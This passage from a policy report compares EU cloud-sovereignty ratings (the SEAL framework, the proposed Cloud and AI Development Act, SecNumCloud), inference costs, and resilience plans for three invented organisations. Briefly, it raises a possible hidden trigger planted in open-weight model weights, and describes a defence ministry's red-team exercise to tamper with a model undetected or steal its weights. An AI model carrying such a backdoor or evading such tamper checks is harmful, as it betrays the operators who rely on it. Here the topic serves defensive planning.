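| Technology | Open standards, open-source software, European processors | Deployment, compute | 15% |
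| Security and compliance | Certificates, monitoring, patches, audits | Deployment, governance | 10% |
| Environmental sustainability | Energy, recycling, emissions | Compute, in part | 5% |

Identity has no objective of its own, and assessors consider it only as part of their list of critical services. Models and data share a 10% weight, so readers can learn very little from the final score about whether a supplier could withdraw a model.

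For each objective, the service also receives a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level, or SEAL:

- SEAL-0: non-EU parties have exclusive control, under non-EU law.
- SEAL-1: EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce, and non-EU parties still have exclusive control.
- SEAL-2: EU law is enforceable, but material foreign dependencies remain.
- SEAL-3: non-EU parties have only marginal control.
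- SEAL-4: the EU has complete control, with no critical foreign dependencies.

The European Commission's June 2026 implementation guidance gives more concrete requirements. On the legal objective, a provider can reach SEAL-2 by setting up separate companies that limit its exposure to foreign export controls, while SEAL-3 requires complete insulation from non-EU law. This difference matters a great deal to a hospital worried about an order like the one of June 2026.

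For data and AI, the step from SEAL-2 to SEAL-3 has less to do with security. SEAL-2 already requires full control of the data, including encryption, and SEAL-3 adds a requirement that the AI be designed in the EU. A French provider that ran the Chinese model Kimi K3 on its own machines would apparently fall short of SEAL-3 on this objective, although nobody in China could read the prompts or switch the model off.

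According to the guidance, assessors use 43 questions. Nine concern only the contractor and its subcontractors. Another 19 apply separately to each technical part of the service, so those 19 questions require 114 answers for a service with six technical parts. Each answer earns points and corresponds to a SEAL. The service's overall SEAL is the lowest it reaches on any objective.

### A service with 68% and SEAL-2

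The score is a weighted sum. For each objective, the assessor divides the points earned by the maximum possible and multiplies the result by the weight. Suppose a service scores 80, 70, 90, 80, 30, 60, 90 and 80 per cent on the eight objectives, in the order of the table. Its total is

0.15×80 + 0.10×70 + 0.10×90 + 0.15×80 + 0.20×30 + 0.15×60 + 0.10×90 + 0.05×80 = 68%.

Suppose also that the service reaches SEAL-3 on everything except its supply chain, where it reaches SEAL-2. The whole service is then rated SEAL-2. Perfect scores on the other seven objectives would raise the total to 86%, but the service would stay at SEAL-2.

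The Commission rejects any bid that falls below the required minimum level on any objective, then uses the score to help rank the remaining bids. Checking the levels first is important because the score alone would hide serious weaknesses, as Singh and Sengupta's index does. A provider with zero on the legal objective and full marks on the others would still score 90%.

The Commission gives low weights to law and security because its procurement procedure already contains significant safeguards in those areas. A hospital that copied the weights into a tender without such safeguards would undervalue protection against foreign orders.

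### The first tender

The Commission first used the framework to buy cloud services for the EU's own institutions and agencies. In April 2026 it awarded four providers a contract worth up to €180 million, according to the European Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026). The providers are Post Telecom of Luxembourg, STACKIT of Germany, Scaleway of France and Proximus of Belgium, according to Simpson's *EU debuts new digital sovereignty assessment tools*.

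The minimum was SEAL-2, so the Commission was prepared to accept services that would lose their security patches after a cut-off.

Simpson reports that the Commission published the explanation and the guidance in response to questions about how it had applied the framework. The guidance comes with a calculator that other public bodies can adapt. The guidance makes the method much clearer, but an outsider would also need the bidders' answers to check the result. The size of the questionnaire is also slightly unclear, since the explanation refers to 48 criteria and the guidance to 43 questions.

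One of the two weaknesses the guidance lists is that the assessment relied on bidders' self-declarations, which took the Commission's staff a lot of effort to evaluate. The guidance calls for standardising the questions and the evidence. This would save work, but bidders can also learn from a standard form what to write.

### Why SEAL-4 is out of reach

The scale's other weakness is its top level, SEAL-4, which the European Commission concedes is "not today relevant" because the EU depends on foreign supply chains for chips and hardware. To reach SEAL-4 on supply chain, a provider must not depend on any non-EU suppliers, so any cloud that runs AI on Nvidia's accelerators fails.

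The Commission suggests relaxing SEAL-4, at least temporarily, so that the scale distinguishes better between providers, especially in their exposure to hostile takeovers. There is a good case for this, because if chips keep every provider below the top level, a provider can't raise its level by closing its last gaps in ownership or law. Dependence on foreign chips is also a slower danger than dependence on a foreign management system, since chips keep running after an embargo.

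However, a relaxed SEAL-4 would still carry the label "full digital sovereignty" unless the Commission also renamed it. A minister who read only the label could easily conclude that the service no longer depended on American chips. Rating hardware separately would avoid this and still show the other differences.

Some buyers need safeguards that the guidance places only at the top level, such as the protection of international institutions from export controls. The International Criminal Court, whose prosecutor lost his Microsoft account after US sanctions, would want that protection whether or not its cloud ran on European chips.

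### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

The framework is binding only in tenders that use it. On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed a law that would extend ratings to most cloud services the public sector buys. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) define four "Union assurance levels", which have similar numbers to the SEALs but use different criteria.

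| Level | Control by a non-EU country or company | Other main requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed | Provider, infrastructure and data in the EU, and safeguards for any support from abroad | The provider, then a national authority |
| 2 | Allowed, with measures that prevent foreign access and disruption | Staff and support in the EU, and audits of security-relevant foreign source code | An independent auditor, then a national authority |
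| 3 | Barred, unless the Commission has approved the country | Staff who are EU citizens | The same |
| 4 | Barred | No foreign control over how the software develops, and the highest cybersecurity certificate | The same |

At levels 1 to 3, a public body can expressly allow some exceptions to the rules on where data stay. Small and medium-sized providers can declare themselves at level 1 without an authority's prior approval.

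A provider that fails any requirement of a lower level cannot qualify for a higher one. This gives the Act the same advantage as the SEAL minimum, because strength in one area cannot make up for weakness in another.

One requirement is that if a foreign country controls a provider, that country must not oblige the provider to report software flaws to the authorities before the flaws are known to have been exploited. The clause seems aimed at China, where rules from 2021 require companies to report new flaws to a ministry within 48 hours. A government that learns of a flaw early could use it for theft or tampering before customers have a fix, a threat that debates about sovereignty often miss.

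All four levels expressly exclude hardware, which avoids the problem with SEAL-4. The proposal addresses hardware in a separate provision, which would require public buyers of innovative cloud services and AI systems to give some credit for European components, though this credit could not decide the award.

### Who would have to buy what

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would give each member state one year from the law's entry into force to carry out a risk assessment, which it would repeat at least every two years. The procedure has four main steps:

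1. The government identifies public activities that use cloud services and help preserve public order, in fields such as health, energy, justice and defence.
2. It considers how sensitive the data are, and what would happen if a foreign country obtained them or the service stopped.
3. It assigns each activity level 2, 3 or 4. The Commission can overrule a choice it finds inadequate.
4. If an activity needs a different cloud, the government has up to 12 months to move it.

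Public bodies whose activities fall outside this group would have to use level 1. A buyer could depart from the rules in exceptional cases if no suitable service existed, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if the cost would be disproportionate. The last exception may be wide, because the articles on procurement set no threshold for disproportionate cost.

This procedure is closer to working from a threat than the SEAL framework is, because it starts with an activity and the harm that could follow. The government in effect considers both compelled disclosure and withdrawal, but must then express them as a single level. A weather service that publishes all its data is concerned only about disruption, while a court with sealed files may be far more concerned about disclosure than about a day without service. Both could be assigned level 3, and one of them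 would be paying for protection it hardly needs.

A public hospital could face level 2 or higher if its government decided that its work helps preserve public order. A private hospital could carry out a similar assessment voluntarily, and the Commission could later make such assessments compulsory for private organisations in critical sectors.

Recognising a cloud service also takes time. After the audit, a national authority has 60 days to assess the evidence, and the other member states then have 60 days to object. If they still disagree, the Commission can make the final decision. Auditors would then review each service every year.

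### Support, objections and progress

The Commission bases its case on how concentrated the European cloud market is. Three non-EU companies control over 70% of it, while the share of EU providers fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. The Commission argues that foreign laws can force these companies to hand over data and that a decision made abroad could interrupt their services. Existing EU rules make it easier to switch provider, but the Commission thinks they do not create enough European alternatives.

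Thirteen European cloud providers joined EU lawmakers and campaign groups in backing the Commission's push, according to Reuters' *European cloud providers back EU push to cut reliance on US tech* (2026). The providers would gain customers from the law, so their support is not strong evidence that it would make anyone safer.

Most of the objections come from outside the EU. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that these critics worry about access to the European market and consider the proposal discriminatory. The Commission calls its approach non-discriminatory and points out that companies from partner countries can still enter the market if they meet the required level.

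The critics are partly right. Ownership matters for withdrawal and disclosure because it largely determines whose orders a provider must obey. It is a poor guide to the risk of theft or careless administration, where a large American provider may do better than a small European one. Some of the criteria are industrial policy. The SEAL framework gives credit for jobs, investment and participation in EU initiatives, none of which would keep a hospital's service running after a cut-off. A foreign provider can reasonably object to losing points on these in a security tender.

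The Commission's own reviewers, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, also had doubts. Their *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) gave the supporting analysis a negative opinion on its second submission. The Board accepted the third version in May.

Other critics think the law would change too little. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a November report for the think tank Open Future, Irion and Warso (2026) argue that it would probably preserve the status quo because about 70% of public-sector activities would stay at level 1, where the proposal does not apply its criteria for assessing foreign access and disruption. They also warn that a public body outside the public-order group might be unable to demand more than level 1.

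Irion also expects level 2 to allow "sovereign cloud" products from the large American companies. That will depend on what auditors accept as proof. The text requires measures that prevent foreign access to customer data, and Microsoft's representative told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee this. A strict auditor might therefore accept an American-controlled provider for storage if customers held the keys, but refuse it for ordinary AI inference, where the machines process readable prompts. A lenient auditor might accept a separate subsidiary and a promise to go to court as proof.

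Level 3 has an exception for "associated" countries, which the Commission could approve later. To be approved, a country must have no measures that could force a provider to disrupt its service or to enforce sanctions that EU or national law does not recognise. After the order of June 2026 and the sanctions on the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, the United States would struggle to meet that condition. Irion worries that the Commission might face geopolitical pressure when it decides, and wants it to consult the public and publish its reasons for each approval, which would be a safeguard that takes little effort.

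The report's recommendation to make several suppliers the default is weaker, because suppliers under different governments would help against withdrawal but would also let more parties read confidential records. The Commission's text only obliges governments to consider using several suppliers, so they can still treat the two threats differently.

The proposal is not yet law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have an equal say in the decision, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*. On 11 November members of Parliament presented a report on the proposal, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). They want the Act to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its industry compete. The centrist Renew group had already called for a "stronger" text, TechCentral.ie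 reports. *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), a law firm analysis on Inside Global Tech, predicts that the assurance levels will be among the most disputed points when the two institutions negotiate.

Even with quick agreement on the law, a government that used the full year for its risk assessment and another 12 months for the move would finish two years after the law entered into force, so a hospital that fears a cut-off next year will have to arrange its own fallback.

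### SecNumCloud and the German criteria

France already has a stricter, pass-or-fail test in force for cloud services, the SecNumCloud qualification. Under version 3.2, from 2022, the provider must have its head office in the EU and keep customers' data there. No single non-EU shareholder may hold more than 24% of its capital or votes, and non-EU shareholders together may not hold more than 39%. These caps keep non-EU investors from gaining a majority, although a minority shareholder might still have some influence.

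S3NS, the Thales venture that runs Google's cloud technology, holds the SecNumCloud qualification, France's strictest test. It would probably do worse under the Commission's framework, because SEAL-3 on supply chain requires most services to be designed in the EU. Level 4 of the proposed Act also looks out of reach, since Google largely decides how the software develops. The results would differ because SecNumCloud concentrates on who can reach the data, while the European schemes also rate who can keep developing the technology. A hospital that mainly fears compelled disclosure should put more weight on the French result.

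Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has separate criteria for security and autonomy. Its C5 catalogue lists security controls, and an independent auditor attests that the provider has them. Providers must also disclose where they process data and which country's law applies. German law has required a C5 attestation for cloud processing of health data since July 2024, and the large American providers have one. A German hospital that has checked only for C5 knows a fair amount about its provider's security but little about who could cut off its service.

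At EU level, some politicians wanted to combine the two. A draft by Sarah Knafo, a far-right French member of the European Parliament, recommended modelling the EU's planned cloud security certificate on the French scheme (Kroet, 2025). The EU has still not adopted the certificate, and the proposed Act would keep it for cybersecurity and use the assurance levels for foreign control. That division seems sensible, because a service can be very secure against criminals and still be fully exposed to foreign court orders.

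### Using a rating to answer a particular threat

A minimum level is the right kind of rule when one weak point is enough for a threat to succeed, but a single overall level doesn't show where that point is. One service may be rated SEAL-2 because it is exposed to foreign courts, another only because it keeps poor records of its hardware suppliers, and a third because of its environmental reporting. The hospital should therefore ask for all eight levels.

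The score can also favour the wrong bidder. Suppose one service scores 50 on law, 60 on data and AI, and 90 on everything else, for a total of 83%. Another scores 90 on law, 90 on data and AI, 50 on supply chain, 60 on technology, and 80 on everything else, for a total of 73%. The first wins, but the second would probably protect patient records better against a foreign order.

Buyers can correct much of this within the Commission's framework, because a tender can set a separate minimum for each objective. A hospital that fears disclosure could require SEAL-3 on law and SEAL-2 on the other objectives. A hospital that fears a long cut-off could require SEAL-3 on the operational and strategic objectives, which would exclude services that lose their updates. Buyers can also change the points for individual answers and decide which services count as critical. The Commission's minimum list does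 not include AI inference, so a hospital that depends on a rented model should add it.

Neither European scheme does much to stop an AI agent from exceeding its authority. A booking agent with permission to delete every appointment is just as dangerous on a SEAL-3 cloud as on any other, so the hospital has to limit the agent's permissions itself. It should also run its own disconnection drill, even on a highly rated service, because an assessment based on documents and bidders' answers can miss a licence server that nobody mentioned.

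## Costs and three worked cases

A buyer can learn from a rating how much control a service offers, but not how much control is worth paying for. Analysts disagree about that, though few, even among advocates of ownership, think a country should own everything.

### Why almost no country can own every layer

Tanner and colleagues conclude that almost no country can feasibly own the full stack, because minerals, chip fabrication, cloud platforms and skilled people are concentrated in different places. They rank China as a leader in every layer and the United States as a leader in every layer except physical inputs such as minerals. But both countries' position in chips rests on design. Taiwan makes nearly all advanced AI chips, according to *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute report (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026).

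Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC all donate to the Brookings Institution, which co-published the infeasibility finding, and all five could lose business if countries tried to supply themselves. The finding still looks sound, because anyone can check where the chips come from.

The spending figures support the same conclusion. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts the expected 2026 capital spending of five American companies at over $700 billion, much of it for AI. In July the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven "gigafactories" (very large AI computing centres), with up to €10 billion of public money. It hopes private investors will add €20 billion or more. Japan's Noetra project, which has 44 investors, is developing models for robots and factories. Its planned computing cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the US government could still interrupt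 its next order.

Song and colleagues warn that the opposite mistake, avoiding the best foreign models in the name of sovereignty, may leave a country less able to defend itself or run its public services, and so more dependent on countries that use those models. They say no state can maximise control, capability and coherent policy all at once. They still want enough domestic computing to keep health care and national security running if access to foreign AI ends.

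This warning is convincing for some tasks, such as defending networks, but weak for others, such as summarising kidney results. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo that followed a June 2026 workshop, describes the distinction between uses that need frontier AI and uses that need only "good enough" AI as critical and often unresolved. Much of the disagreement about ownership is over which uses need frontier AI.

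### The case for owning more

Advocates of a "EuroStack", a set of European-controlled digital infrastructure, mostly reject self-sufficiency too. *Get over your X*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), calls for "just enough" capability in space, chips, cloud and AI to escape the most dangerous dependencies. It predicts that American pressure will outlast the current president.

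The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Debunking EuroStack myths* answers the infeasibility argument most directly, calling it "strategic fatalism". The alliance, which represents small technology firms, says Europe has the talent but lacks the customers, and that private investment would follow if public bodies bought European products. This is the advocates' best argument, because a cloud provider without customers cannot afford the data centres that would attract them. Today's market shares therefore partly reflect what governments chose to buy. Leaving a rented service also gets harder each year, as staff learn the supplier's tools and build on them. A country with a working substitute can bargain for better terms even if it never switches.

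The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation that published the EuroStack proposal, likens the required integration to the introduction of the euro and suggests a possible Buy European Act. Tanner and colleagues put the proposed investment at about €300 billion over ten years. EuroStack, now an association, also wants a strict test of who counts as a European provider, starting with the ultimate parent company. HiPEAC, a European computing network, reports that the test is meant to expose "sovereignty washing", in which foreign companies use local subsidiaries to look compliant.

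Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that a government that has paid for a national champion is tempted to force ministries and companies to use it, however weak it is, and to put off other plans while it waits for the champion to catch up. This is a better objection to EuroStack than the one from ECIPE, a trade-policy think tank in Brussels, which accuses EuroStack's backers of hypocrisy because they rely on American technology every day. That reliance suggests how hard the move would be, but it is also exactly what the backers are complaining about.

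According to the Centre for European Reform (2026), the European Commission says its proposed cloud law would exclude some foreign companies because this is the only adequate protection against a "kill switch" or foreign snooping, not to promote European companies. This security justification is easier to test than an industrial one, because a buyer can ask whether a given exclusion removes someone who could read its data or stop the service. EuroStack may be worthwhile industrial policy, but it would take about a decade, and a hospital that fears a cut-off next year needs protection sooner.

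### Specialise, align, share or hedge

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four strategies for states that can neither lead in AI nor accept complete dependence.

| Strategy | Example | Gain | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise in one part of the supply chain | The Netherlands, home of ASML | Other countries need it too | Betting on the wrong part, or losing the company to a foreign buyer |
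| Align with the United States or China | United Arab Emirates | Fast access to leading models and chips | Little room to manoeuvre if the partner's priorities change |
| Share costs and bargaining with other states | European Union | Scale that no member could afford alone | Slow agreement, and continued reliance on American clouds |
| Hedge among several suppliers | Japan | Freedom to switch | High integration costs, and suspicion from every side |

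All four strategies mainly address withdrawal. Specialising deters it because a country that supplies something essential can threaten to retaliate. But Stanford FSI's memo warns that such a threat may work only once, because customers will then look for other suppliers. Hedging can make compelled disclosure more likely, because more parties can read the data.

Leicht combines hedging with a fallback and matches each measure to a level of risk. Against price rises, he recommends software that lets a customer swap one model for another. A supplier may also ration capacity, perhaps to free chips for its own training runs. Nobody can stockpile AI answers, so he wants countries to spread their demand over providers in different places. Against a complete cut-off, he recommends using secure national data centres for security work and falling back on an allied developer, such as Mistral, whose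 models are somewhat behind the frontier but good enough. Governments would negotiate the main import deals themselves, since an ordinary business contract guarantees little.

Leicht's plan is the most practical of the national plans, because a government can see which risk each expense covers. The deals are its weak point, because Leicht prefers the United States as a partner and Stanford FSI's memo reports that other countries often do not find American assurances credible. The plan also does little for an organisation whose main fear is disclosure.

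Brookings' September paper favors an arrangement in which Europe, Japan and South Korea would pool large training runs and computing capacity, while each country kept control of its own applications. The paper says this would probably cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national funds can plausibly provide only tens of billions. The US government might also object. Reuters reported in August on a draft State Department letter saying that countries in Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain initiative, cannot also join "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

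### A formula for dividing the budget

Singh and Sengupta turn their sovereignty index into a planning model. A government divides a fixed budget among data, compute, models and local norms, and also decides how open to be to foreign partners. It tries to maximise

W = α·S + (1 − α)·G(O) − λ·P(O).

S is the sovereignty index. O is openness, from 0 for a closed country to 1 for a fully networked one. G is the benefit of openness, and P is the exposure that openness brings. The government chooses α, the weight it puts on sovereignty, and λ, how much it minds exposure.

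The first rule is to divide spending so that the last euro brings the same benefit in every area. Capacity in an area grows as 1 − e^(−a·x), where x is spending and a is its productivity, so each extra euro adds less than the one before. Suppose that data and compute have equal weight, that a is 1 per billion euros, and that the government has spent €2 billion on compute and €0.5 billion on data. Ignoring the extra benefit of having both, the next euro adds capacity in proportion to e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61 for data and e^(−2) ≈ 0.14 for compute. The next euro therefore adds about 4.5 times as much capacity in data, and the government should keep spending there until an extra euro adds the same amount in both areas.

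The second rule is to open up until the benefit of a little more openness equals the cost of the added exposure. Singh and Sengupta use G = g·ln(1 + k·O) and P = p·O, which gives

O = (1 − α)·g ÷ (λ·p) − 1/k,

where g and k set the size of the benefit and p is the exposure each unit of openness adds. With α = 0.5, g = 1, k = 4 and λ·p = 0.8, the best level of openness is about 0.38. If λ·p doubles to 1.6, it falls to 0.06. A country would go from moderately open to nearly closed because of one number that nobody has measured.

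The model's assumptions cause further problems. Every unit of openness adds the same exposure, so a country that moves from one foreign supplier to two under different governments appears more exposed, even though its risk of losing service has fallen. A euro spent on compute counts the same whether it buys domestic or imported chips. The model also does not include an opponent who looks for the weakest layer.

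Even a country that wants to use the model has few good inputs for it. India does not regularly publish how busy its public AI chips are or what an hour on one costs. For the economic cost of raising a rupee in tax, Singh and Sengupta rely on a 1987 estimate of 1.54 to 2.17 rupees. They divide this by an assumed α of 0.7 to get a minimum return of 2.2 to 3.1 for each programme, but "sovereignty per rupee" has no agreed unit. They suggest that ministries, states, academics and civil society score the weights, and that a quarterly dashboard track the returns.

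Their practical advice does not require this precision. They recommend that public chips be in use more than 75% of the time and that a government not buy more while existing ones are idle.

### What owned inference costs

Idle chips matter to a single organisation too, because

cost per million tokens = yearly cost ÷ millions of tokens actually served.

In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), who work for Lenovo, which sells servers, tested a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. Buying, powering, cooling and maintaining it costs $1.013 million over five years, or about $203,000 a year. Running Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the server produced 44,400 tokens a second, or about 1.4 trillion a year at full load. At that rate, a million tokens cost about $0.14, compared with $3.60 for the same model through a cloud API.

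Wani and colleagues warn that the advantage shrinks when the server is often idle. Their cost figure does not list staff or security. If the owner also pays $240,000 for two engineers and $100,000 for security monitoring and audits, the yearly cost is about $543,000.

| Share of capacity used | Tokens served in a year | Owned, per million tokens | API, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 140 billion | $3.88 | $3.60 |
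| 70% | 980 billion | $0.55 | $3.60 |

Owning the server breaks even at about 11% use, or about 18% with five engineers, enough to keep one on duty at all hours. The API price matters just as much. For the smaller Qwen3-32B, the API charges only $0.52 per million tokens, while the same server would cost about $0.76 even at 70% use. The comparison covers only generated tokens, although an API also charges for reading prompts and long prompts slow a server down.

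Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured how idle time on rented H100 chips affects the cost per token. With the model Mixtral 8x7B, a million output tokens cost $15.25 at one request a second and $0.87 at 25 requests a second.

One hospital would use far less than 10% of the server's capacity. If its doctors send 500 requests a day and each answer takes 2,000 tokens, the server generates 365 million tokens a year, about 0.03% of its capacity. The API would charge about $1,300 for those tokens, so the hospital would pay roughly $540,000 a year for control, or about $3 a request. That might be reasonable for protecting medical records.

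The choice of model complicates the comparison, because a cheaper model saves money only if its mistakes don't cost more than the difference in price. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) lists $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.8, $30 for GPT-5.5 and $4.40 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Peng and colleagues, at the Taiwanese manufacturer Pegatron, followed one developer for 28 days with Claude and then 28 days with GLM on company hardware. Repairs made up 46% of the code changes with Claude and 75% with GLM.

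Including the developer's time on repairs, GLM was 40% cheaper than Claude if he shared the hardware with colleagues, but 44% more expensive if the company reserved the machine for him alone. The study is good evidence that sharing hardware affects the cost. It is weaker evidence about the models, because the developer also changed software between the two periods and nobody repeated the comparison with other people. Discounts also affect the result. Claude's reduced price for re-reading the same text cut the API bill by 89%, and a further cut of about 45% would have made the two options cost the same.

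Suppliers may have room for such price cuts. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* estimates that a very large cloud company can run one of these trillion-weight Kimi models for $0.13 per million tokens, or $0.06 on a rack-sized system with chips of the same generation. Both figures count prompt and answer tokens. An organisation that buys a server to use for five years risks API prices falling to those costs.

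### Three invented organisations

The three organisations below, their workloads and their tolerances are invented. Each organisation follows the six-step method, which starts with a tolerable loss and ends with a test, and uses the server costs above. The table shows the results.

| Layer | Hospital group | Bank | Defence ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Rented from a domestic provider | Two owned servers, plus rented capacity | Held, with spare chips |
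| Data | Records, keys and logs held | Local copies held, outside readers accepted | Held |
| Models | Replaceable open-weight model | Local open-weight model, two replaceable rented ones | Held, after fine-tuning at home |
| Identity | Sign-in rented, device certificates held | Sign-in rented, standby held | Held |
| Deployment | Rented, but the group controls where prompts go | Held for payment screening | Held |
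| Governance | Limits on the provider's ownership | Exit terms and notice | The ministry's own rules and clearances |

### A hospital group that fears foreign disclosure

A group of twelve hospitals in an EU country sends 6,000 requests a day to an AI assistant. The group can manage without the assistant for a week. But it has decided that nobody subject to the law of a country outside the EU may ever read an identifiable record, so it can accept outages much more easily than additional people reading its records.

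Two servers in separate buildings would cost about $746,000 a year with staff and security. The hospitals generate about 4.4 billion tokens a year, which would cost around $16,000 through an API. A domestic provider would charge about $32,000, even at twice the usual price. Since the threat comes from foreign law, a domestic provider with no American parent and no large American business is enough protection, and the group should rent from one.

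It holds the records, the encryption keys and the logs. It also installs its own certificates on its computers to guard against forged sign-in tokens. The provider and the open-weight model are replaceable. Doctors can still use a rented American model for questions that contain no patient details. The make of the chips matters little here, because an export ban would not disclose anything.

The provider's staff and the group's own administrators can still read records, and courts at home or elsewhere in the EU can order either of them to hand over data. A doctor may also paste a name into the wrong window.

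To test the arrangement, the group can rehearse a court order. It invents a patient with an unmistakable name and processes her records as if she were real for a week, including a day when the main system is overloaded. It then uses its audit rights to ask every supplier for all the data it holds on her. If a company under foreign law can produce her name, the group has overlooked a party that can read patient data. A supplier might overlook a copy, so the group should also search its outgoing traffic for her name before the traffic is encrypted.

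Now suppose some patients are asylum seekers and the group fears its own government as well. A domestic provider becomes a risk, because the government could order it to hand over prompts without telling the group. If the group owned the servers, at about 34 cents a request, the order would come to the group, which could contest it. The group should also delete prompts within hours, because a court cannot obtain deleted prompts.

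### A bank that must survive a supplier's withdrawal

A medium-sized European bank uses AI to decide which suspicious payments to hold. It can go 15 minutes without screening before too many fraudulent payments get through, but three days without its customer chat assistant. The bank already lets outside companies process its transactions, and its board has accepted in writing the risk of disclosure.

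Screening generates 100 billion tokens a year, which would cost $360,000 at the rental price of $3.60 per million. Two owned servers cost $746,000. The extra $386,000 buys the bank a fallback that no supplier can withdraw. The bank needs this fallback on site because it could not negotiate and test a replacement in 15 minutes.

Once the bank has the servers, screening another payment on them costs almost nothing, so it should use them every day instead of keeping them as a standby. Daily use also reveals faults that could go unnoticed in a neglected standby. The local open-weight model handles routine cases, and a rented American model handles the difficult ones. If the American supplier withdraws, a second supplier under another government takes over. The bank holds a small sign-in server, a copy of the settings and the software that routes each case. It rents the chat assistant entirely.

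A US sanctions order naming the bank could still deter the second supplier, which may have American customers. It could also cut the bank off from card and payment networks, which no AI purchase would fix. Over several years the bank would also need replacement chips.

The test takes place on payday, in the busiest hour, without warning to the staff on duty. An engineer blocks the American supplier at the firewall while colleagues send 200 simulated fraudulent payments through the system. They record how long the changeover takes and what share of these payments the bank catches before and after it. Given Pegatron's experience with repairs, the bank should not assume that a working fallback performs as well as the original.

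If the bank could hold suspicious payments for two days instead of 15 minutes, it would not need the servers. A signed contract with the second supplier, saved weights and a rehearsed move would be enough, and the bank would save most of the $386,000.

### A defence ministry facing withdrawal, tampering and theft

A ministry in a mid-sized state uses AI to summarise classified reports and plan the movement of supplies. In a war, it can tolerate losing the system for at most an hour, even if every foreign connection is down for months. It must detect any unapproved change to the model within a day. It cannot tolerate the theft of classified documents or of the model weights it has fine-tuned on them.

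The ministry therefore has to hold nearly everything it can. It runs 20 disconnected servers at two guarded sites, issues its own credentials, and signs every update itself. It employs engineers who can repair the software if the supplier disappears. It cannot make chips, so it stores them. If 9% of its 160 chips fail each year, getting through a three-year embargo with 160 still working takes

160 ÷ 0.91³ ≈ 213 chips,

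or 53 spares. The model began as an open-weight download, and in peacetime the ministry can replace it with a newer one.

The ministry rents frontier models only for unclassified work, which includes some network defence. The Tony Blair Institute's warning about weaker AI applies most strongly here. But the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its promised access to Mythos within days, so the ministry should not make its defence depend on a rented model.

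Protecting against one of these threats can increase another. A second site keeps the service running if the first is destroyed, but gives a thief another place to look for the weights. The ministry can reduce that risk by requiring two officers to approve any export from either site. Disconnecting the system makes theft and remote tampering harder but delays security fixes. The ministry can shorten the delay by carrying in urgent fixes within days.

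The ministry still depends on foreign chipmakers for the next generation of machines. The model's original developer may have left a hidden trigger in the weights. An insider could misuse legitimate access, and the best-funded foreign intelligence services might get in no matter what the ministry does.

For the test, the ministry cuts all outside links for 30 days and hires a team of attackers. The attackers try to change the model without setting off an alarm, and to steal a dummy weights file using an ordinary analyst's account. On an unannounced day, someone switches off the first site, and the second has an hour to take over.

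The ministry would save the most by trusting an ally. If it believed that its main ally would never cut it off, it could rent space in that ally's classified cloud, as in Chatham House's strategy of alignment. It would need no spare chips and far fewer engineers, and it might get better models. It would still have to check the model for changes and accept that the ally could probably read its reports. If the alliance later failed, the ministry would have to find guarded sites, chips and security-cleared engineers, which could take years.
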